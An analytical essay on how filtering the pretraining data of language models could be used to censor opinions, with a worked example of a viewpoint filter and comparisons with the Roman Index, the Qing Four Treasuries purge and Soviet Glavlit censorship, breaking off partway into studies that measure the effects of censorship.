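# Filtering AI Training Data to Impose Values, and What Past Censorship Teaches

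## How training text is filtered and when filtering becomes abuse

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it processes trillions of tokens of existing text, called the corpus, and adjusts its internal parameters whenever a prediction is wrong. What it can write about medicine, history or a government comes from patterns in the corpus, since nobody enters facts or opinions by hand at this stage.

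Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model on it. Pretraining data filtering means removing documents, or parts of documents, from the corpus before pretraining begins. Most of it removes duplicates, spam, pornography and broken pages. Many developers also filter for safety, removing, for example, private data or instructions for making weapons. A government or a company could use the same methods to remove opinions, much as censors have long cut passages from books and stories from newspapers, and the model's users might never learn that anything was missing.

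### From the web to the corpus

The raw text for training comes largely from one archive. The Common Crawl Foundation has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan for anyone to download, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes. Its scan for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. The archive captures only a fraction of existing pages, as *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out, and its crawler skips sites whose owners opt out.

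The Allen Institute for AI published every step it took to build its model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. They first used a blocklist of web addresses to remove pages from spam and adult sites. They then used simple numerical rules to remove documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or were repetitive, and a language detector to remove those not in English. These steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Deleting copies and near-copies reduced it to 9.7 billion.

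Rules like these check only surface features of a document. To judge what a document is about, or how good it is, developers use a classifier, a smaller model that gives each document a score. Someone labels a sample of documents as wanted or unwanted, and the classifier learns which features go with which label. It then scores the entire collection, and the developers keep the documents that meet a threshold they choose. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational subset of Common Crawl text, developers had a language model rate half a million snippets, trained a small model to imitate the ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, and kept whatever scored at least 3. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the same classifier over samples of ordinary web text, a little under a tenth of it scored 3 or higher.

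Developers decide what counts as good text when they choose how to label a filter's training examples. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and forum answers that explain things simply, and the examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages, so "quality" came to mean resemblance to a helpful explanation. For its model Beam, Reflection AI instead wrote a prompt by hand that defined good text for a strong language model, had that model label several hundred thousand documents, and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Fuzzy deduplication left 47 trillion tokens of English web text. Rules then cut this to 14.9 trillion, and the classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion.

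Reflection also tested two popular quality classifiers, one of them from FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of deliberately hard cases that its staff had sorted by hand. It measured the chance that a classifier would rank a good document above a bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two scored 0.65 and 0.52, while Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Hard cases exaggerate disagreement, but these filters seem to detect different properties under the name "quality", depending on what someone put in the prompt or the examples. Changing only the prompt would therefore change which documents are discarded.

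*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to filter documents by the viewpoint they express. The researchers wrote short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a typical white supremacist claim, and had a language model compute how likely each statement was as a continuation of each document. They removed a document if a statement was a likely continuation, because the document probably shared that outlook. New statements would make the method target a different opinion, and the researchers warned that malicious actors could use it to "remove oppositional speech from training data".

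People who reviewed the text the method proposed to remove found only 9.43% of it harmful. Another 5.86% argued against harmful views or described them neutrally, and 83% was harmless. Word blocklists make similar mistakes: they catch a scholarly discussion of a slur and miss a hateful page that avoids the listed words. According to Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022), toxicity filters then in common use could have removed parts of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling that led to the desegregation of American schools.

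### What a viewpoint filter does to the balance of a corpus

Such a filter can change a corpus substantially while removing very little of it. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 5,000 that criticise a government and 20,000 that praise it. A classifier trained to find the criticism has a recall of 95%, so it catches 95 of every 100 critical documents, and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it also flags one in every 100 of the others.

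| Documents | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the government | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Praising the government | 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 |
| Everything else | 975,000 | 9,750 | 965,250 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,700 | 985,300 |

Praise outnumbered criticism by 4 to 1 before the filter ran and by about 79 to 1 afterwards. The filter shrank the corpus by less than 1.5%, far less than ordinary cleaning does. The discarded documents do not look especially political, because the filter removed 9,950 documents by mistake and only about a third of the discards are criticism.

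In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of praise to criticism by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the recall and *f* is the rate at which the filter wrongly removes praise. Here that is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8. Nearly all of the increase comes from recall. A filter that caught only half of the criticism would raise the ratio from 4:1 to about 8:1, while one that caught 99% would raise it to 396:1. The false-positive rate hardly affects the ratio, but it determines what an inspector would find among the discarded documents. At a rate of 0.06%, the filter would wrongly remove only about 600 documents, and almost nine-tenths of the discarded documents would be criticism.

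Such error rates may be hard to achieve for political criticism, which can come as irony, allegory or a bare list of facts. Reflection reports a recall of 96.5% for a filter that finds blank or faded pages in scanned documents and 92.0% for one that finds garbled repetition, both with a false-positive rate of 0.06%, but those faults are much easier to recognise. The 2021 results of Ngo and colleagues are probably a better guide to how an opinion filter goes wrong, though classifiers have improved a great deal since. They also suggest that the errors would not be random, although the calculation assumes they are. Counterspeech and neutral description were about seven times as common in the text marked for removal as in the text marked for keeping. A filter for criticism of a government would likewise tend to catch news reports, court records and histories of what that government did, so the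 loss of information would be worse than the table implies.

### Adding text, and shaping it at the source

Besides removing text, developers tilt a corpus by upsampling, which means adding or repeating favoured text so that it makes up more of the training data. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web documents into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. It then set how often documents from each tier should appear. One of its published curves drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. The team's aim was better performance, and its experiments led it to favour science and software heavily. But the same controls would work equally well for favouring particular opinions.

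In the example above, a developer who deleted nothing and included each piece of praise seven times would move the ratio from 4:1 to 28:1. Matching the filter's 79:1 would take about 20 copies of each, well past the limit of seven that the Olmo 3 team settled on, so removal can shift the proportions further when the unwanted text is scarce. Repetition has an advantage for a developer who wants to hide the bias, because the discarded text shows no sign of it.

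A developer can also add newly written text to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of AI systems that behave badly. The experiments did not test political views, so the result may not apply to them. It is consistent with the plausible idea that removing text works best for limiting what a model knows, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on dangerous technical knowledge, and that adding text works best for shaping how it tends to behave.

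The remaining method, upstream control, requires no access to the developer. It shapes what people publish, so that anyone who later collects the text gets a skewed sample. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes "institutional influence" over how training data is produced. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million state media articles, in 114 languages, in the FineWeb corpora, which are cleaned versions of Common Crawl that many developers use. Crawlers pick up state media easily because the outlets publish a great deal, in many languages and usually free of charge. A developer with no political aim can therefore end up training on text that a government has selected.

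### Filtering compared with later controls

After pretraining, developers have other ways to control what a model says. In post-training, they teach the model how to answer and what to refuse, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. At run time, they can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, or use a separate filter to block unwanted answers. Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare how a would-be censor could use pretraining, post-training and run-time controls in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*.

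| | Pretraining filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the pretraining pipeline | the model's parameters | the running system |
| Computing cost | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

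Run-time control is the least expensive method and the shallowest, because it leaves the model unchanged. *Financial Times* journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping before something outside the model replaced it with a refusal. Post-training changes the model, but further training can undo the change, and users can get around it with prompts known as jailbreaks. Pretraining filtering has the deepest effect because a model cannot repeat material missing from its pretraining data, unless someone adds the material in later training or supplies it with the question. The second exception matters more now that many models search the web while they answer.

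The very high cost in the table is mostly the cost of training a large model. A developer who is going to train one anyway pays only a little more to add the filter. The expense keeps outsiders from using this tool, but it does not restrain the developer or a government that can give the developer orders.

Depth is also why people who worry about dangerous capabilities favour filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) defends it as the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak. It adds that the developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, but an adversary would find that quite expensive. The same asymmetry would help a censor. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs that let people in repressive states reach blocked websites. However, a jailbreak can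 only release what the model has learned, so it can't recover what a thorough pretraining filter has removed.

### When filtering counts as abuse

Ball and Hackemann argue that the techniques for making models behave as intended work regardless of whose intentions they serve. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. They single out two groups with the means to misuse these techniques: governments, which can compel developers by law, and the companies that train the models.

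Every filter suppresses something, so the argument needs a line between use and misuse. The two authors accept that many cases will stay contested, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They call an application misuse, even on the strictest definition, if it meets either of two criteria:

- it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information; or
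- it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it.

If a ministry ordered the filter in the worked example, it would meet the human-rights criterion for abuse. Official demands that models uphold "core socialist values", as in China, invite filters of this kind. If a company ran the same filter unasked, to win the ministry's business, it would meet the private-interest criterion. A filter for nerve-agent recipes meets neither. One classifier can therefore be abusive while an identical one is not, which seems right, since the technique isn't what makes censorship wrong. But both criteria are hard to apply. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights permits limits on rights for morality and public order, and censors regularly cite both. Almost any filter also serves the company that runs it, at least by reducing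 its legal risk. The judgment therefore has to depend mostly on whether users can see the decision and contest it.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) openly describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a multilingual model's training data. It cites a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, which a French government agency exposed in 2024, and Russian laws that make it a crime to express opposing views. After Russia widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda" in 2023, for instance, Russian-language pages on that subject became disproportionately likely to carry the state's view. On this reasoning, the filter corrects a sample that censorship had already skewed.

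TildeOpen's filter is still viewpoint filtering, and a developer in Moscow could describe Western newspapers in similar terms. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the law really had silenced the opposing view and whether the developer disclosed the rule. TildeOpen's filter does well on both, but it would be harder to defend if it also removed the sincere opinions of ordinary Russians.

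### Two objections

There is good evidence that every corpus is a selection and none is neutral, which some would say makes the distinction between filtering and abuse naive. Among the news outlets that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, 58% of politically neutral ones told OpenAI's training crawler to stay out, against 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share of hyperpartisan material from both sides rose. The study shows that a developer who filters nothing still gets a tilted sample, though it does not prove that blocking caused the shift.

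*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moderate position is itself a position and that doing nothing favours whoever is already stronger. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, it also holds that neutrality comes in degrees, so the impossibility of full neutrality does not make every choice acceptable.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. The objection shows that no corpus is neutral in its effects, but not that a developer must aim to favor one side. Aims are hard to prove, as Fisher and colleagues concede, but how far a filter favors one side can in principle be measured. A filter that removes praise and criticism at equal rates leaves their ratio unchanged, however much it removes, while the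 filter in the worked example multiplies the ratio by almost 20. A quality filter that kept more of the polished prose of state newspapers than of the rough prose of dissident blogs would fall somewhere between the two, even if nobody intended it. A developer who measured that effect and left it in place would find it harder to claim it was unintended.

The other objection is that the danger is exaggerated. Governments that want to censor AI have cruder methods, and China, where Western models are unavailable, already uses them. In democracies, courts, constitutions and laws such as the European Union's AI Act offer protection. Ball and Hackemann raise both points themselves. They respond to the second that legal protection requires a state willing and able to enforce it, that many countries have no comparable law, and that in the United States the First Amendment might partly protect a private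 company that manipulated its own model.

They don't directly answer the point about bans, but an answer can be drawn from their paper. A ban applies only within a country's borders, whereas filtered or manipulated public text can enter the training data of foreign models without their developers knowing. They also suggest that companies that want access to a large, strict market may apply its rules to everyone to save the cost of regional versions. This is more speculative, and their own comparison of the stages partly weakens it, since a company can change a system prompt for each country at almost no cost. The argument is stronger for pretraining, where a single expensive run usually serves every market.

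The objection is partly right. A government that already controls the press and bans foreign models can get most of what it wants at home from refusals and output filters, which cost less than a new pretraining run and are easier to adjust when the list of forbidden subjects changes. A pretraining filter gives it extra control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download doesn't include the developer's run-time controls, and users can train away the refusals, but the model still lacks the filtered material until someone who has the missing text trains it on that text.

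## How three past censorship regimes worked and were found out

To put filtered material back into a model, someone has to know it is missing and have a copy of it. Readers under older censors faced the same two problems, and good records survive of how people solved them under three regimes. The Catholic Church maintained its Index of Prohibited Books from 1559 to 1966. In China in the 1770s and early 1780s, the Qianlong Emperor had scholars compile a vast manuscript collection, the Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, while his officials hunted down books hostile to the Qing dynasty. From 1922 to 1991, the Soviet censorship office Glavlit controlled what could appear in print.

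The Chinese case most closely resembles building a training corpus, because a single project gathered, copied, altered and destroyed books. The other two cases differ from it mainly in what they suppressed and how many people had to know about the suppression.

| | Roman Index | Qing purge | Glavlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drew up the list | cardinals, advised by theologians | provincial officials proposed titles and the court decided | the censorship office, under Party direction |
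| What they suppressed | authors, books, passages | mostly books and authors, some passages | facts and names, as well as books |
| When censors acted | before and after printing | after printing | mostly before printing |
| Who could see the list | anyone | officials, and the public in part | censors |

### The Roman Index

Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. From 1571 a committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, updated it with the help of theologians who read suspect books and reported on them. Some entries stayed on the list long after the disputes behind them had ended. The last edition, the *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* of 1948, still lists an early seventeenth-century English account of the proceedings against Henry Garnet, a Jesuit whom the English government executed over the Gunpowder Plot.

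An entry in the Index could ban all of an author's works (*opera omnia*), all of an author's romances (*omnes fabulae amatoriae*), or a single book, listed by title. When Rome made most of the *opera omnia* entries, a note in the Index exempted works unconnected with religion, unless its general rules forbade them. The 1929 edition dropped that note, and in 1940 Rome confirmed that *opera omnia* now covered everything the author had written, which made existing bans much wider without adding any names.

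Rome could also order expurgation, which means removing or altering passages in a book that otherwise stays in circulation. Copernicus had argued in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun. Rome banned his book in 1616 until it was corrected, according to the bookseller's description *Catholic Index of Prohibited Books*, from Sokol Books. The Congregation published the corrections four years later. They were few, and several changed a statement that the Earth moves into a supposition that astronomers could use in their calculations. Owners could make the changes with a pen and keep using the book.

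The Index was law only where a Catholic state made it so. Elsewhere, Catholics were bound by conscience to obey it, though they could ask for permission to read a forbidden book. In 1753 Benedict XIV laid down rules of procedure, citing frequent complaints about unjust bans.

Authors censored themselves even where Rome had no power. René Descartes was living in the Protestant Dutch Republic when he learned that the Inquisition had condemned Galileo in 1633. He withheld *The World*, a treatise that assumed a moving Earth, and it was published only after his death. Rome never had to ban it, so a historian working only from the Index would not know that Descartes had withheld it.

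### The Complete Library of the Four Treasuries

The Qing emperors were Manchus who had conquered a far larger Chinese population in the seventeenth century, and they feared histories that described the conquest from the losing side. For a long time they mostly punished people. In *The Literary Inquisition of Ch'ien-Lung* (1935), the American historian L. C. Goodrich held that before Qianlong the state took no action against books, and that shops went on selling the works of condemned authors. *The Situation of Chinese Censorship under Emperor Yongzheng* (Okamoto, 1998) cites this view but describes harsher conditions. An edict of 1724 against "dissolute romances" already prescribed a hundred blows for a reader who bought one, and publishers were choosing their words with care.

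*The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty* (Wang, 2024) uses the emperor's edicts to trace the great collection back to an ordinary request for books. In 1771 Qianlong told provincial governors to look for works of lasting value and to leave out examination essays, useless genealogies, private letters and samples of calligraphy. Officials were to buy books in shops at the going rate, print from privately owned woodblocks at government expense, and have manuscripts copied and the originals returned. Before sending anything, they had to submit a catalogue with each book's title, author, dynasty and main contents. By 1774 five provinces had opened temporary "book bureaus", which relied on local teachers because, unlike the governors, they came from the area and knew who owned which books.

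Owners and governors held books back. In 1772 the emperor complained that the catalogues contained too few works by well-known scholars of the previous dynasty, the Ming, and guessed that people were afraid of prosecution. The next year he promised not to punish anyone over flaws in old books. In 1774 he pointed out that the provinces had reported more than 10,000 titles without calling any of them offensive, which he considered impossible.

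Qianlong's reasoning was sound. If each title had independently had a one in a thousand chance of being offensive, the probability of finding none among 10,000 would have been about 1 in 22,000. The governors were either leaving such books out or not looking for them. Qianlong could detect the omission from the numbers only because he already knew how freely late Ming authors had written about the Manchus.

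The edict of 1774 started a separate search for offensive books, which soon settled into a cycle:

1. Local officials announced which titles or kinds of content were offensive, asked owners to hand them in, and searched for the rest.
2. Provincial staff examined what arrived. If a book was offensive, they also seized the carved woodblocks, so that nobody could print it again.
3. The governor sent the material to the Grand Council, the emperor's highest advisers, who reviewed it and destroyed what they condemned.
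4. The court sent the newly banned titles back to all the governors, who looked for more copies.

Officials collected more books when they had something to gain. In December 1776 Haicheng, the governor of Jiangxi, reported more than 8,000 volumes after paying owners and booksellers double the normal price. The emperor sent this report to the governors of two richer provinces, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, and asked why they had found less. Sanbao, the governor of Zhejiang, then sent men who were waiting for teaching posts to their home districts with money to buy books, and ranked them for appointment by how many they brought back. Between April and July 1777 his province delivered 1,319 books. His scheme rewarded the men for collecting harmless books too.

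Because the government paid high prices for offensive books, a peddler of second-hand goods named Xu Jingguo toured towns and villages buying them to resell to it. He received 1.5 taels of silver for fifteen volumes. Wang infers that the same demand encouraged some publishers to print more of these books. That is possible, but one peddler's case and the presence of banned titles on publishers' lists are weak evidence for it.

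#### What the court suppressed, and how much was lost

Bai, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, count about 3,102 banned books. Officials banned 72% of them for their content and the rest because they had banned everything by the author. The categories with the highest share of bans were chronicle history, imperial decrees and memorials, military strategy, and various religions. Medicine and dictionary-like works were among the least affected. One typical banned book, *Record of the Northern Expedition*, documented battles against Qing troops at the end of the Ming. Okamoto adds that more than nine-tenths of the banned books dated from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so the purge focused quite narrowly on one period and the subjects that made it dangerous.

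Banning books because of the people connected with them could affect works that had nothing to do with any offence. Decades earlier, officials had banned Li Yu's story collection *Silent Operas*, which contained nothing objectionable, because the man who paid for its publication was convicted in another case.

Many works were not burned. More than 3,800 scholars on the library project copied roughly 3,500 works in full and described some 6,700 others in a catalogue without copying them. Scribes eventually produced seven sets of the complete manuscript. The court also ordered changes to several hundred titles that it was willing to leave in circulation.

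Estimates of the damage differ. R. Kent Guy, whose *The Emperor's Four Treasuries* (1987) is the leading study in English, gives more than 2,400 banned titles and another 400 to 500 that had to be revised, as Wang reports. Bai and colleagues reach their higher figure by combining the official summary with catalogues that historians compiled later. A common estimate for individual copies is about 150,000. All of these figures count bans or seizures. Some accounts treat nearly 3,000 works as destroyed, which is probably too high because many banned books survived. But historians suspect that the official lists are incomplete, so some lost works may be missing from every count.

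#### Whether the library was a trap

Historians disagree about whether the emperor planned the purge from the start. Goodrich treated the library as part of a censorship campaign, and *The Literary Way to Retribution*, in Taiwan Review (1986), describes a hidden purpose behind the call for books. Guy saw the library as mainly a scholarly project that coincided with largely independent censorship.

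The order of events supports Guy's account. Wang finds no sign that the book bureaus censored anything before 1773, and the emperor's tone hardened only after the governors had disappointed him. Yet within three years of the first edict, the state was using its new offices, catalogues and local contacts to find books to destroy. Guy's account is the more worrying of the two for AI training data, because in it people who collected texts for a respectable reason built most of what a censor needed without plotting to do so.

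#### How authors and publishers censored themselves

The rules were vague, and officials often searched for more than the list required. Neighbours reported one another, sometimes out of spite. Most owners of banned books lost only the books. When officials in Guangdong recommended executing relatives of the poet Qu Dajun for keeping his writings, the Qianlong emperor refused and ordered only the books destroyed. But there were also about 100 "literary inquisitions" during his reign, in which the state could execute an author, an editor, a publisher and members of their families. Bai and colleagues argue that uncertain rules and rare but severe punishment made people cautious about much more than the banned titles, and publishing in the heavily banned subjects stayed depressed for decades.

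Scholars had learned the habit much earlier. Okamoto describes writers who burned their own risky work and titled what remained *Fenyu ji*, "remnants of the burning". Others circulated manuscripts privately, published anonymously, or cut the dangerous passages from new editions. In 1757, after officials arrested Peng Chuanwu in connection with his father's case, he told them that his copy of the novel *Water Margin* had been burned in the stove because it was banned.

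Enforcement was weaker away from the big cities. Woodblock printing cost little to set up, so small publishers could work almost anywhere. Sibao, a cluster of villages in the mountains of Fujian, became a centre of the trade. The property records of one publishing house there include 77 titles, 12 of them banned. Another had 103 titles, 13 of them banned.

### Glavlit and the restricted stacks

The Soviet government set up Glavlit in 1922 under its education ministry. The office's later official title mentioned only protecting state secrets in the press. Its staff guarded military and technical secrets, but they also kept politically unwelcome material out of print. They worked from a confidential list of information barred from open publications, and publishers needed their approval before printing.

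A single fact could therefore be suppressed in any book or newspaper where it appeared. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982), the newest edition of the official encyclopedia left out all mention of Stalin's mass purges, which the Soviet leadership had denounced in 1956. The subject had been permissible for a time but no longer was. Readers could not tell whether a censor, an editor or a Party official had removed it.

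Libraries kept restricted books that were already in print in closed stacks called the *spetskhran*, or special storage. To use them, a reader needed a security clearance or written permission from the security department at work. The stacks held writings associated with disgraced leaders such as Leon Trotsky and Nikolai Bukharin, the publications of Russian émigrés, and foreign books and journals, including scientific and technical ones. The same rules covered technical material that might help an enemy and material that embarrassed the Party. Because the state kept the copies, this suppression was easier to reverse than the Qing burning of books.

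Soviet writers and editors knew roughly what the censors would reject, and cut it before submitting their work. Some authors wrote "for the drawer", with no hope of publication. Pressure came from the Party as well as from the censors. As late as 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991), Party ideologues were pushing the compilers of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia to describe Lenin as a great leader and teacher. The compilers, by then free to write what they liked, complained that they no longer knew what was true.

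### How outsiders found the omissions

A published list of banned books can also help readers find books of interest. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, compiled such a list for Protestant use, the *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis* (1627). According to its Latin title, it covers books banned by the papal side and editions that Catholic censors had expurgated or intended to expurgate, and was prepared for the Bodleian, especially its curators. A librarian could use it to see which books Rome wanted suppressed and which editions censors had altered.

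This is the basis of a popular story that James used the Catholic indexes as a buying guide. The title fits the story well, but Davis (1970), in *Problems in the Life of a University Librarian*, notes that James had resigned in 1620, so by 1627 he could only advise the people who ran the library. He may also have consulted the indexes while in office, though Davis's account of how he and the founder, Sir Thomas Bodley, selected books does not mention it.

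James also looked for altered passages. *Athenæ Oxonienses*, a biographical dictionary of Oxford writers, lists among his works a 1626 collection of supposed papal corruptions in the texts of early Christian authors such as Cyprian and Ambrose, and an appeal for help in restoring authors "corrupted by Papists". Such work depends on collation, which means comparing copies of a text line by line. A difference between two copies gave other scholars something definite to check, but it did not prove that a Catholic editor had falsified one of them, since James was a partisan and copyists make mistakes.

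Okamoto uses the same method on Qing books. One surviving copy of an anthology dated 1704 is missing the name of its editor, Lü Liuliang, a scholar whose writings against Manchu rule so angered the court that it had his corpse dug up and mutilated decades after his death. In later editions of the works of Sun Chengzong, a Ming author, the name of his disciple is unreadable. The revised edition of the collected writings *Xiong Xiangmin gong ji* drops the word "brigands", which an earlier edition used for the Manchus, and a reader who owned only the revised edition would not have noticed the change.

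Those changes seem to have come partly from nervous publishers rather than the court. Collation can establish what changed, and often roughly when, but establishing who ordered the change takes other evidence. That evidence exists for the Qing purge because officials sent the emperor reports on what they had seized, and the court sent back lists of titles to look for. This paperwork made the purge effective and is now the main evidence of what it suppressed. Guy estimates that between a third and a half of the original documents survive.

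The Soviet example is the best known. Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, fell from power in the summer of 1953. Subscribers to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia already had its fifth volume, which included a flattering article about him. In early 1954, according to Abraham Brumberg, who edited the American journal *Problems of Communism*, the publisher sent subscribers a letter. *Time* reported when the letter arrived that it recommended cutting out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait with scissors or a razor blade and replacing them with the enclosed pages. A translation in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* adds that owners were to leave a margin to which they could paste the new pages. The new pages expanded the article on the Bering Sea to about ten times its former length, with at least four photographs.

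The publisher could reach the books only through their owners, so it had to give every owner the exact page numbers of the passage it wanted to hide. Anyone who ignored the advice then had both versions and a letter linking them. Accounts agree on the essential point but differ in small details. Brumberg puts the article in Volume II, and some versions have the Bering Strait in place of the Bering Sea.

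In all these cases, exposure required the censor's list, another copy of the text, or an insider. A list shows what the censors meant to suppress, though it may be incomplete and they may have failed. A second copy shows that a text changed. An insider can explain who wanted the change and why, as the encyclopedia compilers did when they described pressure from Party ideologues, but may have reasons to shift the blame. Qianlong came closest to an exception when he inferred from 10,000 clean titles that the governors' selection was skewed, but he still had to send people out to find copies to learn which books were missing.

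### Where the comparison with a training corpus holds

The strongest resemblance to data filtering is in how the work is organised. Qing governors catalogued books by title, author, dynasty and contents to avoid wasting effort. Developers label text by topic and quality for equally ordinary reasons, and once the labels exist, removing one more kind of text takes little extra work.

The methods also correspond fairly well. Banning everything by Lü Liuliang was like putting a website on a blocklist, since both are easy to apply and ignore what a particular text contains. Bans by content required someone to read and judge each text, which a classifier now does. The court sent newly banned titles back to the provinces, so each discovery widened the next search, much as developers retrain a classifier on examples it missed. Sanbao's competition for teaching posts had roughly the same effect as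 lowering a classifier's threshold, which catches more of the targeted text but also more harmless text.

Judgments of quality can do as much damage as political ones. While the Bodleian was becoming a refuge for books that Rome had banned, Bodley was trying to keep out English plays and almanacs, which he called "baggage bookes" and "riffe raffes". He preferred large volumes in learned languages and thought plays and almanacs did not belong in a scholar's library, though he had no wish to suppress Shakespeare or Marlowe. The library later became famous for the material he disliked. An agreement of 1610 protected those books better than his judgment did, because it required the Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, to supply a copy of every work its members printed.

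### Where the comparison fails

Qing officials burned books and woodblocks, and some works were lost entirely. A filter removes a document from one developer's corpus and leaves the original in place. Because Common Crawl publishes its scans, a critic who suspects a removal can often find the page. But web pages disappear, the archive is incomplete, and developers also train on licensed or private text that outsiders may never see.

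In all three regimes, much of the censorship was done by people who censored themselves out of fear. A filter alone doesn't create that fear, because a blogger whose posts a classifier discards loses no property and will probably never find out. Filtering should therefore cause much less self-censorship than the Qing or Soviet systems did. But in a country that also punishes writers, fear has already reduced what they publish before any crawler collects it.

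Many facts are harder to censor now because more sources repeat them. A single editorial decision could keep Stalin's purges out of the only official Soviet encyclopedia. Today a great many web pages in many languages describe the purges, and a filter that misses even one in twenty of them leaves plenty for a model to learn from. Filters work better against rare material, such as testimony about a local massacre that survives on only a handful of sites. Users can also consult another model, a search engine or a library, whereas few people under Qianlong or Stalin could safely look for other sources.

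A modern censor can keep its work secret more easily than these regimes could. Rome had to publish its list because printers, priests and ordinary readers all had to obey it. Qianlong had to circulate titles to officials in every province, and the Soviet publisher had to write to its subscribers. Anyone who helped enforce a ban could also reveal it. A company applies its filter in one place, using a prompt or a set of examples that only a few employees may have read. Glavlit's confidential list is the closest precedent, but even that needed a large staff of censors.

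A model can't be compared line by line with an uncensored copy, as Okamoto did with two editions of the same book. Cutting a page from an encyclopedia leaves a stub, and crossing out a sentence leaves ink. A model shows no such marks, and it will usually still produce a fluent answer from whatever relevant text remained. If a developer released two versions of a corpus, researchers could compare them as Okamoto did, but someone who has only the model must rely on indirect statistical tests.

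### Complete erasure leaves no record

Historians can study suppression only if it was incomplete or recorded. The estimates for the Qing purge would miss a book if officials burned every copy and never listed it. The true total behind the figure of 3,102 would be about 3,450 if the surviving lists include nine-tenths of the suppressed works, and about 6,200 if they include half. The lists alone cannot show which total is closer to the truth.

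Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their data on Chinese publishing, which come from a catalogue of surviving books. They tested whether the more heavily censored subjects had lost a larger share of their known editions, and found no systematic relationship. But the catalogue can record a missing edition only if another edition of the same book survives, so the test leaves out works that vanished entirely. They call the evidence only suggestive. Texts that nobody dared to write are even harder to detect, because they never existed. We know of Descartes's treatise because he wrote it, mentioned it in letters and kept the manuscript.

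The same bias affects any lesson drawn from James, Okamoto or the Beria letter. They show what it took to uncover some acts of censorship, but not how many others succeeded, so we can't conclude from a few famous discoveries that censors usually get caught.

A developer filtering a training corpus can avoid some of this uncertainty by saving the removed documents, or at least a list of them. The Qing court kept such a list because its officials needed the titles for their next search. An automatic filter can run without one, so the record will exist only if the developer decides to keep it or someone else requires it.

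## Measured effects of censorship on knowledge and belief

Old lists and surviving copies can show what a censor removed, but not how the removal affected the people who would have read it. To measure that effect, researchers must compare those affected with authors, places or people that the censorship did not reach. They have usually relied on accidents of timing or geography, such as a ban that began in one city before another, or a new textbook that some provinces adopted a year early.

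Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same years. The result is misleading if something else happened to the affected group at the same time. This is often the case with censorship, because governments that remove books tend to punish authors and rewrite school lessons as well.

### Books that printers stopped printing

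Authorities other than Rome also published indexes. Paris issued one in 1544, Louvain in 1546 and Venice in 1549, and several others followed. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) used these dates to test whether the bans worked. It matched 2,118 listed authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe before 1651. For each index, it compared listed authors with unlisted ones in cities within 500 kilometres, over the three decades before the ban and the three after.

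The main measure is the chance that a city's printers published anything by a given author in a given decade. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to unlisted authors.

| Index | Chance before the ban | Overall change | Inside the issuer's territory | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
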